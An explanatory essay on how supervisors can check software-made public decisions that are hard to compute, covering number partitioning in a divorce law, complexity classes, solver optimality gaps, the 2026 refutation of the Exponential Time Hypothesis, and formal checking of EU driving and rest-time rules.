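# Auditing public decisions that are easy to check but hard to solve

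## A supervisor who cannot recompute the best decision

Some laws and public programmes require the best possible outcome. For example, a kidney exchange may have to arrange as many transplants as possible, a grid operator may have to find the cheapest schedule of power stations that meets demand, and a court may have to divide property as equally as possible. Software usually makes these decisions because there are far too many alternatives for an official to go through. Another body, which may be a regulator, an auditor, a court or a ministry, must then satisfy itself that the decision is correct. Here, *supervisor* means any such body. The supervisor often cannot repeat the computation, but it may still be able to check the answer, because checking an answer can take far less work than finding it. This difference in work is called the *verification asymmetry*.

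In *Le Nozze di Giustizia*, a paper that introduces lawyers to mathematical logic, Joosten and Montoya García (2024) imagine a divorce law that assigns a value in euros to every item a couple owns together, then divides the items so that the difference between the partners' totals is as small as possible. They write that the law looks decent enough and that one can picture a computer working out the division. They then consider the position of legal supervisors who want to be sure that the computer was fair. Each item can go to either partner, so n items allow 2ⁿ divisions. Four items allow 16, and 1,000 items allow 2¹⁰⁰⁰, a number with 302 digits. Nobody could write all these divisions down, because the visible universe holds at most about 10¹⁰⁰ elementary particles, and no computer would have had time to go through them, because fewer than 10¹⁸ seconds have passed since the big bang.

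The arithmetic is right, but it rules out only checking by trying every division. Joosten and Montoya García expect some readers to suspect a cleverer method. They reply that easy savings, such as skipping the divisions that give one partner everything, barely reduce the total. They add that for many problems of this sort, theorists can prove that no method is much better than trying everything, while for others this is only a conjecture. They do not say which group the divorce law belongs to. It belongs with the conjectures, and when the values are modest whole numbers, there are methods that do not require trying every division.

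### Five items

Suppose that in a smaller household, Anna and Ben own five items worth 8, 7, 6, 5 and 4 thousand euros, 30 thousand in all. *The Easiest Hard Problem* (Mertens, 2003) uses the same five numbers to explain number partitioning, which means splitting a list of numbers into two groups with totals as close as possible. An obvious method is to start with the most valuable item and give each one in turn to whichever partner has less so far. Anna gets the 8, Ben gets the 7 and the 6, and Anna gets the 5, which leaves them with 13 each. Whoever gets the 4, the result is 17 against 13. Each step was sensible, but giving one partner the 8 and 7 and the other the 6, 5 and 4 would have left them with 15 each.

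The division into 17 and 13 is *feasible*, meaning that it breaks none of the stated rules. A clerk can confirm this by going through the list once and checking that every item has a value and exactly one new owner. A feasible outcome is *optimal* if no other feasible outcome beats it on the stated objective, here the size of the difference. Ben's lawyer can show that the 17–13 division is not optimal without repeating the search, by giving the court the 15–15 division and letting it add up two short columns. The 15–15 division is a *witness*, an object that proves the answer to a question is yes by being exhibited. The question here was whether some division leaves a difference smaller than 4.

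Confirming that an outcome is the best requires a *bound*, which is a proved limit on how good any feasible outcome can be. The bound for the 15–15 division is trivial, because no difference can be smaller than zero and this one is zero. If the values are instead 8, 8, 8, 3 and 3, the total is still 30, but the closest possible division is 16–14. Zero remains a valid bound, but it does not prove that 16–14 is the best. A court cannot see that 15–15 is impossible by inspecting any single division; it needs an argument that covers all of them. Here the argument is short, because a partner can hold zero to three of the 8s and zero to two of the 3s, and none of the twelve combinations adds up to 15. With a thousand assorted items, the argument may be enormous. Much of a supervisor's difficulty arises because a single better outcome refutes a claim that an outcome is the best, while proving the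 claim requires an argument that covers every feasible outcome.

### P, NP and NP-hard

The Clay Mathematics Institute's *P vs NP* gives the example of a university with dormitory places for 100 of its 400 applicants. The dean has supplied a list of pairs of students who must not both receive a place. If a colleague proposes 100 names, checking them is easy, because they make only 4,950 pairs to compare with the dean's list. Finding 100 suitable names from scratch seems much harder, since there are more ways of choosing 100 students from 400 than there are atoms in the known universe.

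*NP* is the class of yes-or-no questions like this one, for which every yes has a witness that someone can check quickly. *P* is the class of questions that a computer can answer quickly without help. Fortnow (2022), in *Fifty Years of P vs. NP and the Possibility of the Impossible*, suggests thinking of the two as "efficiently checkable" and "efficiently computable". "Quickly" here means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, such as its square or cube. Doubling the number of items quadruples work that grows with the square, whereas adding a single item doubles work that grows as 2ⁿ for n items.

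Every question in P is also in NP. In 1971, the computer scientist Stephen Cook posed the P versus NP problem, which is whether every question in NP is also in P. AI systems have recently proved many famous conjectures, but Fortnow still counted P versus NP as unsolved in *Another Step Towards Optiland*, a November 2026 post on the blog Computational Complexity.

A problem is *NP-hard* if a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Nobody knows a method for any NP-hard problem that is fast on all cases. Number partitioning, which is the problem the divorce law poses, is a classic example, as Mertens notes. The best algorithms for Subset Sum, a close relative of the divorce problem, still take roughly the square root of 2ⁿ steps, and the much faster method that OpenAI's AI found in October 2026 for 3-SAT, a logic problem, does not help, according to Computational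 Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026).

NP-hardness describes a problem's worst cases, and the cases that arise in practice are often easier. Fortnow describes how the mathematician Bill Cook and colleagues computed the shortest walking tour of 49,687 British pubs. The number of possible tours is roughly a 3 followed by 211,761 zeros, yet Cook's team found the shortest one and proved that no other is shorter. By 2026 Fortnow was asking on the blog what P = NP would let anyone do, apart from breaking codes, that other methods do not already allow. So a supervisor should not infer from a problem's NP-hardness that the software probably missed the best outcome. But there is no guarantee that covers every case in advance, so each decision needs its own evidence.

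### How a solver searches, and where it stops

The software behind such decisions is usually a *solver*, a general program that searches for feasible or optimal outcomes once someone has written down the choices, the rules and the objective. The better solvers can often handle tens of thousands of choices and hundreds of thousands of rules because they rule out many alternatives at once.

Mertens applies a method by the computer scientist Richard Korf to the five items, and the search is small enough to follow by hand. Every division either separates the two most valuable items or keeps them together, so the search has two branches.

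The first branch contains the divisions that separate the 8 from the 7. Whoever has the 8 is then 1 ahead, so the pair acts like a single item worth 1, leaving 6, 5, 4 and 1 to balance. Repeatedly replacing the two largest numbers with their difference turns 6 and 5 into another 1, then 4 and 1 into 3, then 3 and 1 into 2, which corresponds to a division of 16 against 14. This method can fail on longer lists, but it provably finds the best result for four numbers or fewer. Nothing else in this branch can therefore beat a difference of 2, so the solver can skip the rest without checking it, which computer scientists call pruning.

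In the other branch, the 8 and the 7 go to the same partner, so they count as one item worth 15. Since 15 is at least as much as the remaining items combined, the best choice is to give all of those to the other partner. The difference is then zero, the lowest possible, so the search ends. The method has established the best division after constructing two of the 32 ways to divide five items between two people.

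Suppose the solver had run out of time after the first branch. It would have returned 16 against 14 with a bound of zero, and a supervisor could tell that the division was feasible and at most 2 away from the best, but not whether a better one existed. The distance between the outcome found and the best proved bound is the *optimality gap*, usually given as a percentage. It can be tiny. Cook and colleagues also have a tour of more than two million stars, 28,884,456 parsecs long, which is provably within 683 parsecs of the shortest, a gap of about 0.002 per cent. Korf's method is what *A complete anytime algorithm for balanced number partitioning* calls an "anytime" algorithm, because it keeps finding better divisions as it runs, until it finds the best one and proves that it is the best.

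Large solvers stop in much the same way. In *Parameters*, a chapter of a handbook on Google's solver CP-SAT, Krupke advises setting a time limit because a run on a large problem might otherwise go on indefinitely. When the run ends, the solver returns a status. "Optimal" means the search is complete. "Feasible" means the solver found an outcome, perhaps with a bound to judge it by. "Infeasible" means no outcome can satisfy all the rules, and "unknown" means the solver neither found an outcome nor showed that none exists.

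A log that Krupke prints shows how a solver spent its time. The task was to make a number as small as possible. The first solution scored 43, and within about a hundredth of a second the solver had reached 14, which turned out to be the best score. It then needed until almost the third second to rule out everything lower. The solver spent nearly the whole run on this proof, but a user who is told the result is "optimal" sees none of it. A supervisor who relies on that word is trusting the solver, unless the solver also writes out its reasoning as a proof log that a separate, simpler program can check.

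### Three questions about one decision

A supervisor reviewing a finished decision may want to know whether it obeys the rules, whether it is the best one possible, and whether the program the authority declared produced it. The answers can differ. Suppose a court has announced a program that gives each next item to the partner who has less so far. If a clerk runs it faithfully and gets a 17–13 division, the result obeys the rules and came from the declared program, but it is not the best, because a 15–15 division was possible. If the clerk ignores the program and works out the 15–15 division by hand, the result obeys the rules and is the best possible, but the declared program did not produce it.

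Even when an outcome is provably the best, it is worth asking about the program, because other outcomes may be equally good. A split of fifteen against fifteen can give the 8 and the 7 to either Anna or Ben, and the imagined law has no rule for choosing. If the 8 is a car that both of them want, an official could favour the same sort of partner in case after case, and every decision would pass a test for optimality.

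In *Accountable Algorithms*, Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2016) call the property missing here "procedural regularity", meaning that the authority made each decision under an announced set of rules and applied them consistently. They point out that however open a government is about its rules, people can still wonder whether it used them in their own case. A traveller whom security staff pull aside may suspect that an official acted on a whim. Publishing the source code does not remove the suspicion, because even experts struggle to predict from code what a program will do, and the published code may not be the code that ran.

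Evidence that is decisive on one of these points can be worthless on another. The list of items and new owners is enough to show that a division obeys the rules. A better division refutes a claim of optimality and a matching bound proves it, but neither shows which program ran. A perfect record that the declared program processed the declared data doesn't show how good its answer is. An auditor who reports that a system "has been verified" therefore tells the public very little without saying which claim the evidence supports.

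All such evidence takes the objective and the data as given. Joosten and Montoya García argue that mathematical certainty holds between formal statements and the idealised objects they describe, such as numbers, but that the step from numbers to the world rests on trust and common sense. Under the divorce law, the euro amounts come from somebody's valuation, so a division that is optimal to the last cent inherits every mistake in it. Krupke similarly warns solver users that a bound applies to the model, and that both the model and the data are usually imperfect.

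Perfect data would not make the objective a good one either. Kroll and colleagues write that procedural regularity does not guarantee that the practices are good policy. A proof of optimality does not guarantee this either. The imagined law measures fairness only in euros. If giving the piano to the partner who cannot play it brings the two totals one euro closer, the law requires that division, and objections to it belong with the legislators.

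## Theory: what can and cannot be checked cheaply

An authority can present its division of a couple's property, and a critic can present a better one, but presenting a division doesn't show that no better one exists. So "easy to check" describes some claims about a decision much better than others, and complexity theory, the study of how much work problems require, explains why. The theory also implies that a supervisor could supervise the imagined divorce law on a laptop, although Joosten and Montoya García present this as a task too big for the universe.

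### Proving that nothing better exists

Theorists usually replace the search for a best outcome with yes-or-no questions. One such question is whether some division of a list of items leaves a difference smaller than a given amount d. This question is in NP, because any such division is a witness for yes. The opposite question is whether every division leaves a difference of at least d, and a division with a smaller difference is a witness for no. *coNP* is the class of questions like this one, for which every no has a witness that someone can check quickly. An authority that calls a division with difference d optimal is claiming that the answer to the second question is yes, and membership in coNP does not guarantee a witness for that answer.

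The university with 100 dormitory places has the same difficulty. The housing office can show the dean that 100 compatible applicants exist by listing their names, but if it reports that no such group exists, it is unclear what evidence it could provide other than a record of its whole search.

Some questions have short witnesses for both yes and no answers. Suppose an office wants to give each of 100 applicants a different job, and each applicant qualifies only for certain jobs. Philip Hall proved in 1935 that if this is impossible, some group of applicants qualifies, between them, for fewer jobs than the group has members. The office can therefore always justify its failure by naming such a group. Nobody has found anything comparable for number partitioning, and there is reason to doubt that anyone will.

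Suppose someone designed a certificate for the divorce law. Every optimal division would come with a proof that it is optimal, which a simple program could check quickly. The proof would be no longer than some fixed power of the length of the list of items. The following steps show what else would follow.

1. Take any list of whole numbers with an even total that has no equal split, such as 8, 8, 8, 3 and 3. One of its divisions is the best, and that division leaves a difference greater than zero.
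2. By assumption, this division has a short certificate of optimality. Anyone can add up the two columns, see that they differ, and run the checker on the certificate. If the certificate is valid, the list has no equal split, since an equal split would beat the division on the table.
3. Nobody can produce such evidence for a list that does have an equal split, because there every optimal division has equal columns. So the statement "this list has no equal split" now has a short witness, just as the opposite statement always did.
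4. Number partitioning is NP-hard because, for every question in NP, there is a fast way to translate it into a list of numbers that has an equal split exactly when the answer to the original question is yes. The dean's question becomes such a list too. If the answer to it is no, the list has no equal split, and step 3 supplies a witness. The dean can repeat the translation, check the witness and accept the no.
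5. Every question in NP would therefore have short witnesses for its noes as well as its yeses, which would put it in coNP. Swapping yes and no throughout shows that every question in coNP would be in NP. The two classes would be the same, or NP = coNP.

Conversely, if NP = coNP, every true claim that no division beats d has a short witness, which is the certificate the scheme requires.

Most complexity theorists expect NP and coNP to differ. If they do, every certificate scheme for this law must fail on some lists. Nobody has proved that they differ. A proof would also show that P does not equal NP, because if P equalled NP, a computer could quickly answer every question in NP, whether the answer was yes or no, and NP and coNP would be the same.

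A supervisor may still be able to check a particular list, because the argument applies only to schemes that must work for every list. One list can have a one-line proof even if others do not. The argument also concerns only whether short certificates exist. Even if NP = coNP were proved, finding the certificates might take authorities as much work as finding the best outcomes does now.

*CASP* (Li and Hai, 2026) describes recognisable classes of cases in which an NP-hard problem has a checkable proof that an answer is exactly optimal. In its method, a machine-learning model proposes parts of the search space to ignore, and a verifier accepts a proposal only if the accompanying evidence is valid. If the number of choices still open is then proportional to the logarithm of the original number, a program can try every remaining combination. For example, reducing 1,000 yes-or-no choices to 10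 leaves only 1,024 combinations. On cases unlike the training data, answers lost up to 26 per cent of the best achievable value when trained models discarded parts of the search without this check, while the same models' proposals caused no loss when they were checked.

### The divorce law on a laptop

NP-hardness covers lists of numbers with any number of digits, but a divorce court works in euros and cents, which allows a shortcut. If two divisions give Anna the same total, they also give Ben the same total, so there is no legal reason to prefer one of them. A program therefore only needs to track which totals are possible. Computer scientists call this way of reusing partial results *dynamic programming*.

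For the list 8, 8, 8, 3 and 3, the program starts with 0, Anna's total before anyone assigns an item. It then takes the items one by one, adds each item's value to every total on its list, and merges the results with the old totals. The three 8s give 0, 8, 16 and 24. The first 3 gives the new totals 3, 11, 19 and 27, and the second gives 6, 14, 22 and 30. The 32 divisions produce only 12 different totals, and those nearest to half of 30 are 14 and 16. Because the list covers every division, this proves that the smallest possible difference is 2.

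The work grows with the number of items times their total value, counted in the smallest unit of money. Suppose 1,000 items are worth €1 million in all, which is 10⁸ cents. The program can store the possible totals as a row of yes-or-no marks, one for each number of cents up to half the estate, because one partner always has half or less. These 50 million marks fit into about 6 megabytes. Updating all of them for each of the 1,000 items takes 50 billion steps, but a processor handles 64 marks at once, so the job takes about 800 million operations, which an ordinary laptop finishes in seconds. To recover an actual division, the program can also record which item first made each total possible and work backwards from the best one, which needs about 100 megabytes of memory.

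As Joosten and Montoya García calculate, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ divisions, but Anna's total can take at most 100,000,001 different values. A supervisor can therefore compute the smallest possible difference independently and compare it with the authority's result. Even for a fortune of €100 billion in 1,000 items, the computation would need only about 600 gigabytes of memory and, at a billion operations a second, a little under a day.

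None of this shows that P = NP, because theorists measure speed against the length of the input, and the length of a number is its count of digits. Adding a digit to every value in a list of 1,000 items adds 1,000 characters to the input but makes the row of marks ten times as long. If each value had 100 digits, the row would need more marks than there are elementary particles in the visible universe. Mertens calls this dependence on the size of the numbers "pseudo polynomiality".

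### Differences that prove themselves

Often a supervisor does not need this program either. The partners' totals add up to the value of the estate, so the difference between them must be an odd number of cents if the estate is worth an odd number of cents, and an even number otherwise. No division can therefore have a difference below one cent for an odd estate or below zero for an even one. If a division reaches that limit, a clerk can confirm that it is optimal just by adding up the columns. Mertens calls such divisions perfect.

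Valuers seldom work in cents, and rounding can make a proof easier. If they round every item to the nearest €50 and the estate totals €1,000,050, it consists of 20,001 units of €50. Because that number is odd, every division leaves a difference of at least €50.

A single valuable item can also make it easy to prove that a division is as equal as possible. Suppose the house accounts for €600,000 of an estate of €1 million. Whoever gets the house has at least €600,000, which leaves the other partner with at most €400,000, so the difference is at least €200,000. Giving everything else to the other partner achieves this minimum. The proof takes one line, however many items make up the rest of the estate.

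Where no such argument applies, a division with a difference of €3 is still known to be within €3 of the best, because the difference cannot be less than zero. A sensible court might accept that division, but the imagined law would not allow it to, because the law requires the smallest possible difference.

### When partitioning becomes hard

Lists can be troublesome when no item dominates and the best difference is neither zero nor one. Mertens explains when to expect this, using a model that draws N values at random, each a whole number of up to B binary digits. There are 2ᴺ divisions, and most of their differences fall within a range roughly √N times 2ᴮ wide. If the divisions far outnumber the possible differences, some of them will almost certainly land on zero. If the possible differences far outnumber the divisions, probably none will. The expected number of perfect divisions is about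 2 to the power of

N − B − ½ log₂ N + 0.47,

so the balance tips when the values have almost as many binary digits as there are items. Physicists call an abrupt change like this a *phase transition*.

If 1,000 items are worth up to about €10,000 each, each value in cents has up to 20 binary digits. The formula then gives about 2⁹⁷⁵ perfect divisions, a number with 294 digits. A perfect division almost certainly exists because there are so many possible divisions, which is also what looked like the obstacle to supervision.

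Finding a perfect division is a separate task, since perfect divisions are still a tiny fraction of all possible divisions. Mertens reports simulations of Korf's search method on random lists of 20-digit binary numbers, averaged over 10,000 lists for each length. The work grew exponentially up to about 23 items and then began to fall. Beyond 80 items, the first division the method built was perfect. The cruder rule of giving the next item to whichever partner has less so far would need a list of more than 839,000 items to do as well.

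Even at the peak of 23 items, partitioning is easy because there are only about 8 million possible divisions, and a computer can go through them all. With 1,000 items, it becomes hard only when each value has about 995 binary digits, or 300 decimal digits, which is far more than any valuer has used for a piece of furniture.

Beyond that point, partitioning is as hard as its reputation suggests. Perfect divisions are too rare to count on, so a supervisor cannot expect to confirm from the result alone that no better division exists. According to Mertens, no search order then finds the best division sooner than a random order would. Pruning, which sharply cut the search on five items, barely helps either. In the simulations, one complete method still visited about 2⁰·⁸⁸ᴺ of the 2ᴺ positions. The fastest known methods take roughly 2ᴺᐟ² steps, which is more than 10¹⁵⁰ for 1,000 items.

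Researchers initially disagreed about whether number partitioning has this transition. The physicist Fu concluded that it doesn't, but the computer scientists Gent and Walsh found the transition in simulations, and Mertens derived its position in *Phase Transition in the Number Partitioning Problem*. Mertens's later derivation, given above, is "a bit sloppy" in his own words, but it agrees with the rigorous proof that Borgs, Chayes and Pittel published in 2001. They also proved that the best division is unique in the hard region.

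These results describe random lists, but the values in actual estates are not random. One house may be worth more than everything else combined, valuers round their figures, and twelve matching chairs have the same price. Such patterns can remove the perfect divisions that the formula predicts. But the row of marks works wherever the values came from, so for €1 million counted in cents, its guarantee covers every list of 1,000 items, including one designed to be difficult.

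### How far the infeasibility argument reaches

Joosten and Montoya García's argument holds for a supervisor who only tries the divisions one at a time. With known methods, it also holds for 1,000 values of several hundred digits each. It fails for the law they wrote, which puts a euro amount on each item.

A modest change to the law, dividing the estate among more heirs, would give a better example of a decision that is easy to check but hard to solve. If three heirs share an estate of €1 million, the program must keep track of about 5 × 10¹⁵ pairs of totals. With ten heirs, there are more than 10⁶⁰ combinations, too many for the method to work. The authority could still prove that an equal division exists by producing one that gives every heir the same amount to within a cent. But if it failed to find one, it could no longer use the program's record of totals to show that none exists.

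Other objectives contain no large numbers, so keeping the numbers small does not help. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Nobody knows a method significantly faster than trying every group of 300. The dean's search for 100 compatible students has the same structure, as would a law requiring an agency to approve the largest possible set of mutually compatible applications. Joosten and Montoya García's pessimism applies much better to such laws than to the divorce law, although particular cases can still be easy.

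They also write that theorists have proved many problems of this sort to need roughly exhaustive search, but no one has proved this for any problem in NP. Such a proof would show that P and NP differ, which is still an open question. Proofs of this kind do exist for some other problems, such as perfect play in chess on boards of any size, but those problems have no witness that anyone can check quickly to confirm that a position is winning. A journal article claimed in 2025 to prove that SAT, the general problem of satisfying a set of logical conditions, requires exhaustive search. Allender and Williams (2025), in *Comment on "SAT Requires Exhaustive Search"*, replied that it "falls far short of a proof" because it makes an unwarranted assumption about all possible algorithms. Theorists remain a long way from such a result. The blog post *Respect the P v NP Problem* suggests that would-be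 solvers first prove that SAT has no algorithm whose running time grows with the square of the input's length, and predicts that they will fail at that too.

### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Without a proof, theorists often argued from a conjecture, the *Exponential Time Hypothesis*, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999. It concerns 3-SAT, a version of SAT in which each condition involves at most three yes-or-no variables. One condition might be that Anna gets the car, or Ben gets the piano, or the couple sells the house. Solving 3-SAT means deciding whether any of the 2ⁿ possible settings of n variables satisfies every condition.

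3-SAT can be solved without trying all 2ⁿ assignments of its n variables. In *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (2026), the consultant John D. Cook describes a method that Monien and Speckenmeyer published in 1985, whose number of steps grows roughly as 1.618ⁿ. For 100 variables, that is about 10²¹ steps instead of 10³⁰. The exponential time hypothesis allowed for further improvements of this kind, but held that for some constant c greater than zero, every algorithm would need at least 2ᶜⁿ steps in the worst case.

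In October 2026, AI systems at two companies showed that there is no such floor. OpenAI announced its algorithm on 26 October with a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) followed a day later, also with a Lean proof. An internal Claude model had found the paper's core algorithm on 16 October without human input. Both algorithms count the settings that satisfy all the conditions, so a count of zero proves that no such setting exists.

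The improvement is real but grows very slowly with the number of variables, n. In the running time that Computational Complexity gives for OpenAI's algorithm, the exponent, previously a constant times n, is also multiplied by log log n/√(log n), which shrinks towards zero as n grows. With logarithms to base 2, and leaving the constant aside, this factor is about 0.97 for a million variables. For 10³⁰ variables, far more than any computer could store, it is still about 0.665.

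In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Stefan Szeider used the parameters in OpenAI's paper to calculate how large an input must be before its algorithm does anything other than exhaustive search. The version that achieves the announced speed tries every setting on all inputs with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits. The version in the paper's main text does so up to 2 to the power of ten billion variables. On any input that fits in a computer's memory, OpenAI's algorithm is therefore exhaustive search, and the method from 1985 is faster. The calculation applies to OpenAI's choices of parameters and does not rule out a practical algorithm based on the same work. So far, though, an agency that schedules power stations or assigns places has gained no new tool.

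The algorithm would not help with the divorce law even if it were practical. A program can translate a partitioning problem into 3-SAT, but the formula has to spell out the additions digit by digit. For 1,000 values of 1,000 binary digits, the formula needs on the order of a million logical variables, and a running time with an exponent somewhat below a million is no improvement on 2¹⁰⁰⁰. The algorithm also doesn't speed up the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest tour of a list of places. Computational Complexity explains that a subexponential method for every problem in NP would require a far faster algorithm for 3-SAT.

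But many claims about difficulty are now less well supported. For example, theorists had shown that if the Exponential Time Hypothesis is true, the obvious way to find k mutual friends among n people, checking every group of k, is essentially the best possible. Since the hypothesis is false, that argument no longer supports its conclusion. The conclusion may still be true, and no one has found a better method, but an expert who tells a court that the search is hard "assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis" is now assuming something false.

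Theorists have begun to propose weaker assumptions. Bill Gasarch, in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), reprints notes from two years earlier in which he expected the Exponential Time Hypothesis and two similar conjectures to hold. AI systems refuted all three within about a month. One of the other two concerned 3SUM, the problem of finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero. The standard method takes about n² steps, and Anthropic's takes about n¹·⁹⁹⁹². For a million numbers, ignoring constants, that saves around one per cent. Gasarch suggests replacing the Exponential Time Hypothesis with the assumption that 3-SAT needs more than 2 to the power of nᶜ steps for some c between zero and one. Under that assumption, solving 3-SAT would still be impractically slow on large worst cases, and P and NP would still differ.

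Gasarch gives two reasons for believing that they do, neither of which is a proof. Many people have looked for fast methods and failed, and a fast method for SAT would give one for every problem in NP, which seems too good to be true. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of a related result, VP ≠ VNP, which is an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, explains that it compares two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. Additions and multiplications suffice to compute the determinant efficiently, but for the permanent the number of operations must grow faster than any fixed power of the table's size. Theorists had regarded proving VP ≠ VNP as a warm-up for P ≠ NP since the late 1970s.

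Whether P equals NP is still an open question, as is whether NP equals coNP. Fortnow, in *Computational Complexity* on 3 December 2026, called P versus NP the biggest open problem in mathematics and advised readers not to expect AI to settle it soon. An authority that declines to prove its decision optimal therefore cannot cite a theorem to justify declining. It can point to the failure of known methods on its own cases, and a supervisor is entitled to ask which methods it tried and how large the remaining gap was.

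## Formal analysis of a law: driving and rest times in the EU

Regulation 561/2006 of the European Union limits how long lorry and bus drivers may drive and sets how long they must rest. Logicians have probably studied it more closely than any other law that software enforces. A tachograph in the vehicle records what the driver does, and when police stop a lorry, a program checks the record for violations. In *The Second Order Traffic Fine* (2019), de Almeida Borges, Conejero Rodríguez and colleagues explain that the program's verdict can lead to a fine on the spot or sometimes to prison, and that many of these verdicts are wrong.

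*Model-checking in the Foundations of Algorithmic Law* (Müller and Joosten, 2023) translates nearly all of the Regulation into a form a computer can apply. In the version it uses, a driver must take a 45-minute break after four and a half hours of driving, or split it into a break of 15 minutes and a later one of 30. A driver may drive for up to nine hours between two daily rests, or ten hours at most twice a week, and for no more than 56 hours in one week and 90 in any two consecutive weeks. A daily rest lasts 11 hours, which a driver may sometimes cut to nine. A weekly rest lasts 45 hours, which a driver may sometimes cut to 24 and make up later.

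The tachograph record shows one of three activities for each minute, so Müller and Joosten treat the record as a string of the letters d (driving), r (resting) and w (other work). The string dddwrr means three minutes of driving, one of other work and two of rest. A two-month record is a string of 87,840 letters, which is too long for anyone to check without a program.

Producing the string already involves legal rules, because the device records activity by the second and another EU regulation determines how to convert seconds into minutes. A minute between two driving minutes counts as driving. Any other minute takes the type of its longest continuous activity, or the latest of these if there is a tie. The result can depend on where each minute starts. Joosten and Montoya García report that the law requires Coordinated Universal Time, but that all tachographs used a clock that ignores leap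 seconds and was therefore 27 seconds off. They describe an artificial five-hour pattern of activity that counts entirely as rest on one clock and entirely as driving on the other.

### Judging a record and planning a week

Müller and Joosten distinguish checking a record, which means deciding whether a string is legal, from scheduling. Scheduling means extending the driver's record by one week, or 10,080 letters, with as much driving as the law allows. There are 3¹⁰⁰⁸⁰ ways to fill the week, a number with 4,810 digits.

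A haulier may produce the plan by any method, because the law constrains only the result. *The Specification Problem of Legal Expert Systems* (Merigoux, 2022) calls such rules "result-constrained" and notes that the basic way to supervise them is to check each output. Here, a supervisor can add the planned week to the record and run the checker to see whether the plan is feasible.

The law's limits are sometimes also enough to prove that a plan is optimal. A legal week can contain at most 56 hours of driving, with four days of nine hours and two of ten. If the driver drove for 50 hours last week, the two-week limit leaves 40 for this one, so a legal plan with 40 hours of driving is optimal. Proving optimality takes more work when rest obligations or the driver's current record keep every legal plan below these bounds.

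Müller and Joosten also consider consistency, meaning whether any record could comply with a law. The same method can test whether a particular kind of behaviour could ever be legal. Their example, which probably should not be legal, is two minutes of driving and two of rest, repeated 135 times. This keeps a driver in the cab for nine hours without a proper break, but it satisfies the rule on breaks because it contains only four and a half hours of driving.

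### Writing the limits in logic

Müller and Joosten wanted one checker that takes both a law and a record as input, rather than a new program for every law. The law then has to be written in a formal language, and the choice of language matters a great deal.

Engineers often describe the required behaviour of hardware and software in *linear temporal logic*, which has expressions for "at the next moment" and "until". It has no counter, so the straightforward way to state the 56-hour limit is to list every permitted pattern of driving minutes and require the week to match one of them. There are more than 10²⁷⁸⁴ ways to choose 3,360 driving minutes out of the 10,080 in a week, and each needs its own clause. Shorter formulations exist, and Müller and Joosten do not rule them out. Theorists can express "at most k of n statements are true" in a formula whose length grows only as a fixed power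 of n, but a lawyer could hardly recognise the 56-hour limit in it.

*Monadic second-order logic*, which can also refer to sets of moments, expresses the Regulation much more naturally. A theorem by the logician Büchi gives a way to turn any sentence of this logic into a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states. The automaton reads the record once, letter by letter, so its running time is proportional to the length of the record. But the number of states can grow with the length n of the sentence faster than 2^n, 2^(2^n), or any such tower of fixed height. Müller and Joosten therefore rejected this method as too slow.

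### Automata with stopwatches

Their solution is an automaton with stopwatches. It has twelve states, including driving, other work and several kinds of rest, and each stopwatch runs only in certain states. For the rule on breaks, one stopwatch runs during driving and counts up to 271 minutes, and another runs during breaks. The automaton can leave the driving state only if the driving stopwatch shows 270 minutes or less, so after a 271st minute it stays in that state and cannot accept the record. A break of at least 45 minutes resets both stopwatches. The 56-hour limit, which took more than 10²⁷⁸⁴ clauses in the other language, needs one stopwatch that runs during driving and restarts every Monday.

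Some records allow several interpretations, such as when a long rest might count as either a daily or a weekly one. The automaton may take any permitted route, and the record is legal if at least one route ends in acceptance. An accepting route can serve as a certificate of legality, because a simple program can follow it minute by minute and check that every step obeys the rules.

Müller and Joosten prove that one method can check records against any law written in this form. Its running time grows with the product of the square of the automaton's size, the number of possible combinations of stopwatch readings, and the length of the record. The same formula applies to scheduling, with the planned minutes added to the length of the record. The scheduler works through the week one minute at a time. For each state and combination of readings, it keeps only the largest number of driving minutes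 that leads there, then traces the best result back to recover the plan. This is dynamic programming again, and it avoids going through all 3¹⁰⁰⁸⁰ possible weeks. The method for consistency is slower because its running time grows with the cube of both the automaton's size and the number of combinations.

The limits in Regulation 561 give about 6 × 10⁴⁰ combinations, and Müller and Joosten concede that this casts doubt on whether the method is practical. Checking should usually be far easier than the formula suggests, because the record determines most of the readings. If a driver has driven for 200 minutes since the last full break, the driving stopwatch can only show 200, and a checker can ignore all other values. A scheduler can rule out fewer values because the coming week is still open. Scheduling may therefore take much more work than checking in practice, even though the two formulas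 are almost identical.

Probably no general method avoids this growth. With c stopwatches that each count to t, there are roughly tᶜ combinations, and such a method would have to keep c out of the exponent. Müller and Joosten prove that a method that did this for every such law, or even just for those with two activities, would also give a way to find k mutual friends among n people in which k no longer affects the power of n. Nobody has found such a way, although the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis removed one argument that it is impossible. A program written only for Regulation 561 could still be faster than the general one.

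### A ten-hour day across Sunday midnight

Article 6.1 of the Regulation allows a daily driving time of ten hours at most twice a week. The Regulation defines a week as running from midnight at the start of Monday to midnight at the end of Sunday, but it defines daily driving time as the driving between one rest and the next. A driver can therefore drive for ten hours between Sunday evening and Monday morning, and the text does not specify which week this period belongs to. The 56-hour weekly limit does not have this problem, because it counts minutes and every minute falls in one week.

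Suppose a driver has two ten-hour periods wholly inside week 1, none inside week 2 and two inside week 3. Two more cross midnight, one between weeks 1 and 2 and the other between weeks 2 and 3. There are four ways to count them:

| First crossing counts in | Second crossing counts in | Long periods in weeks 1, 2 and 3 | Periods over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| week 1 | week 2 | 3, 1, 2 | 1 |
| week 1 | week 3 | 3, 0, 3 | 2 |
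| week 2 | week 2 | 2, 2, 2 | 0 |
| week 2 | week 3 | 2, 1, 3 | 1 |

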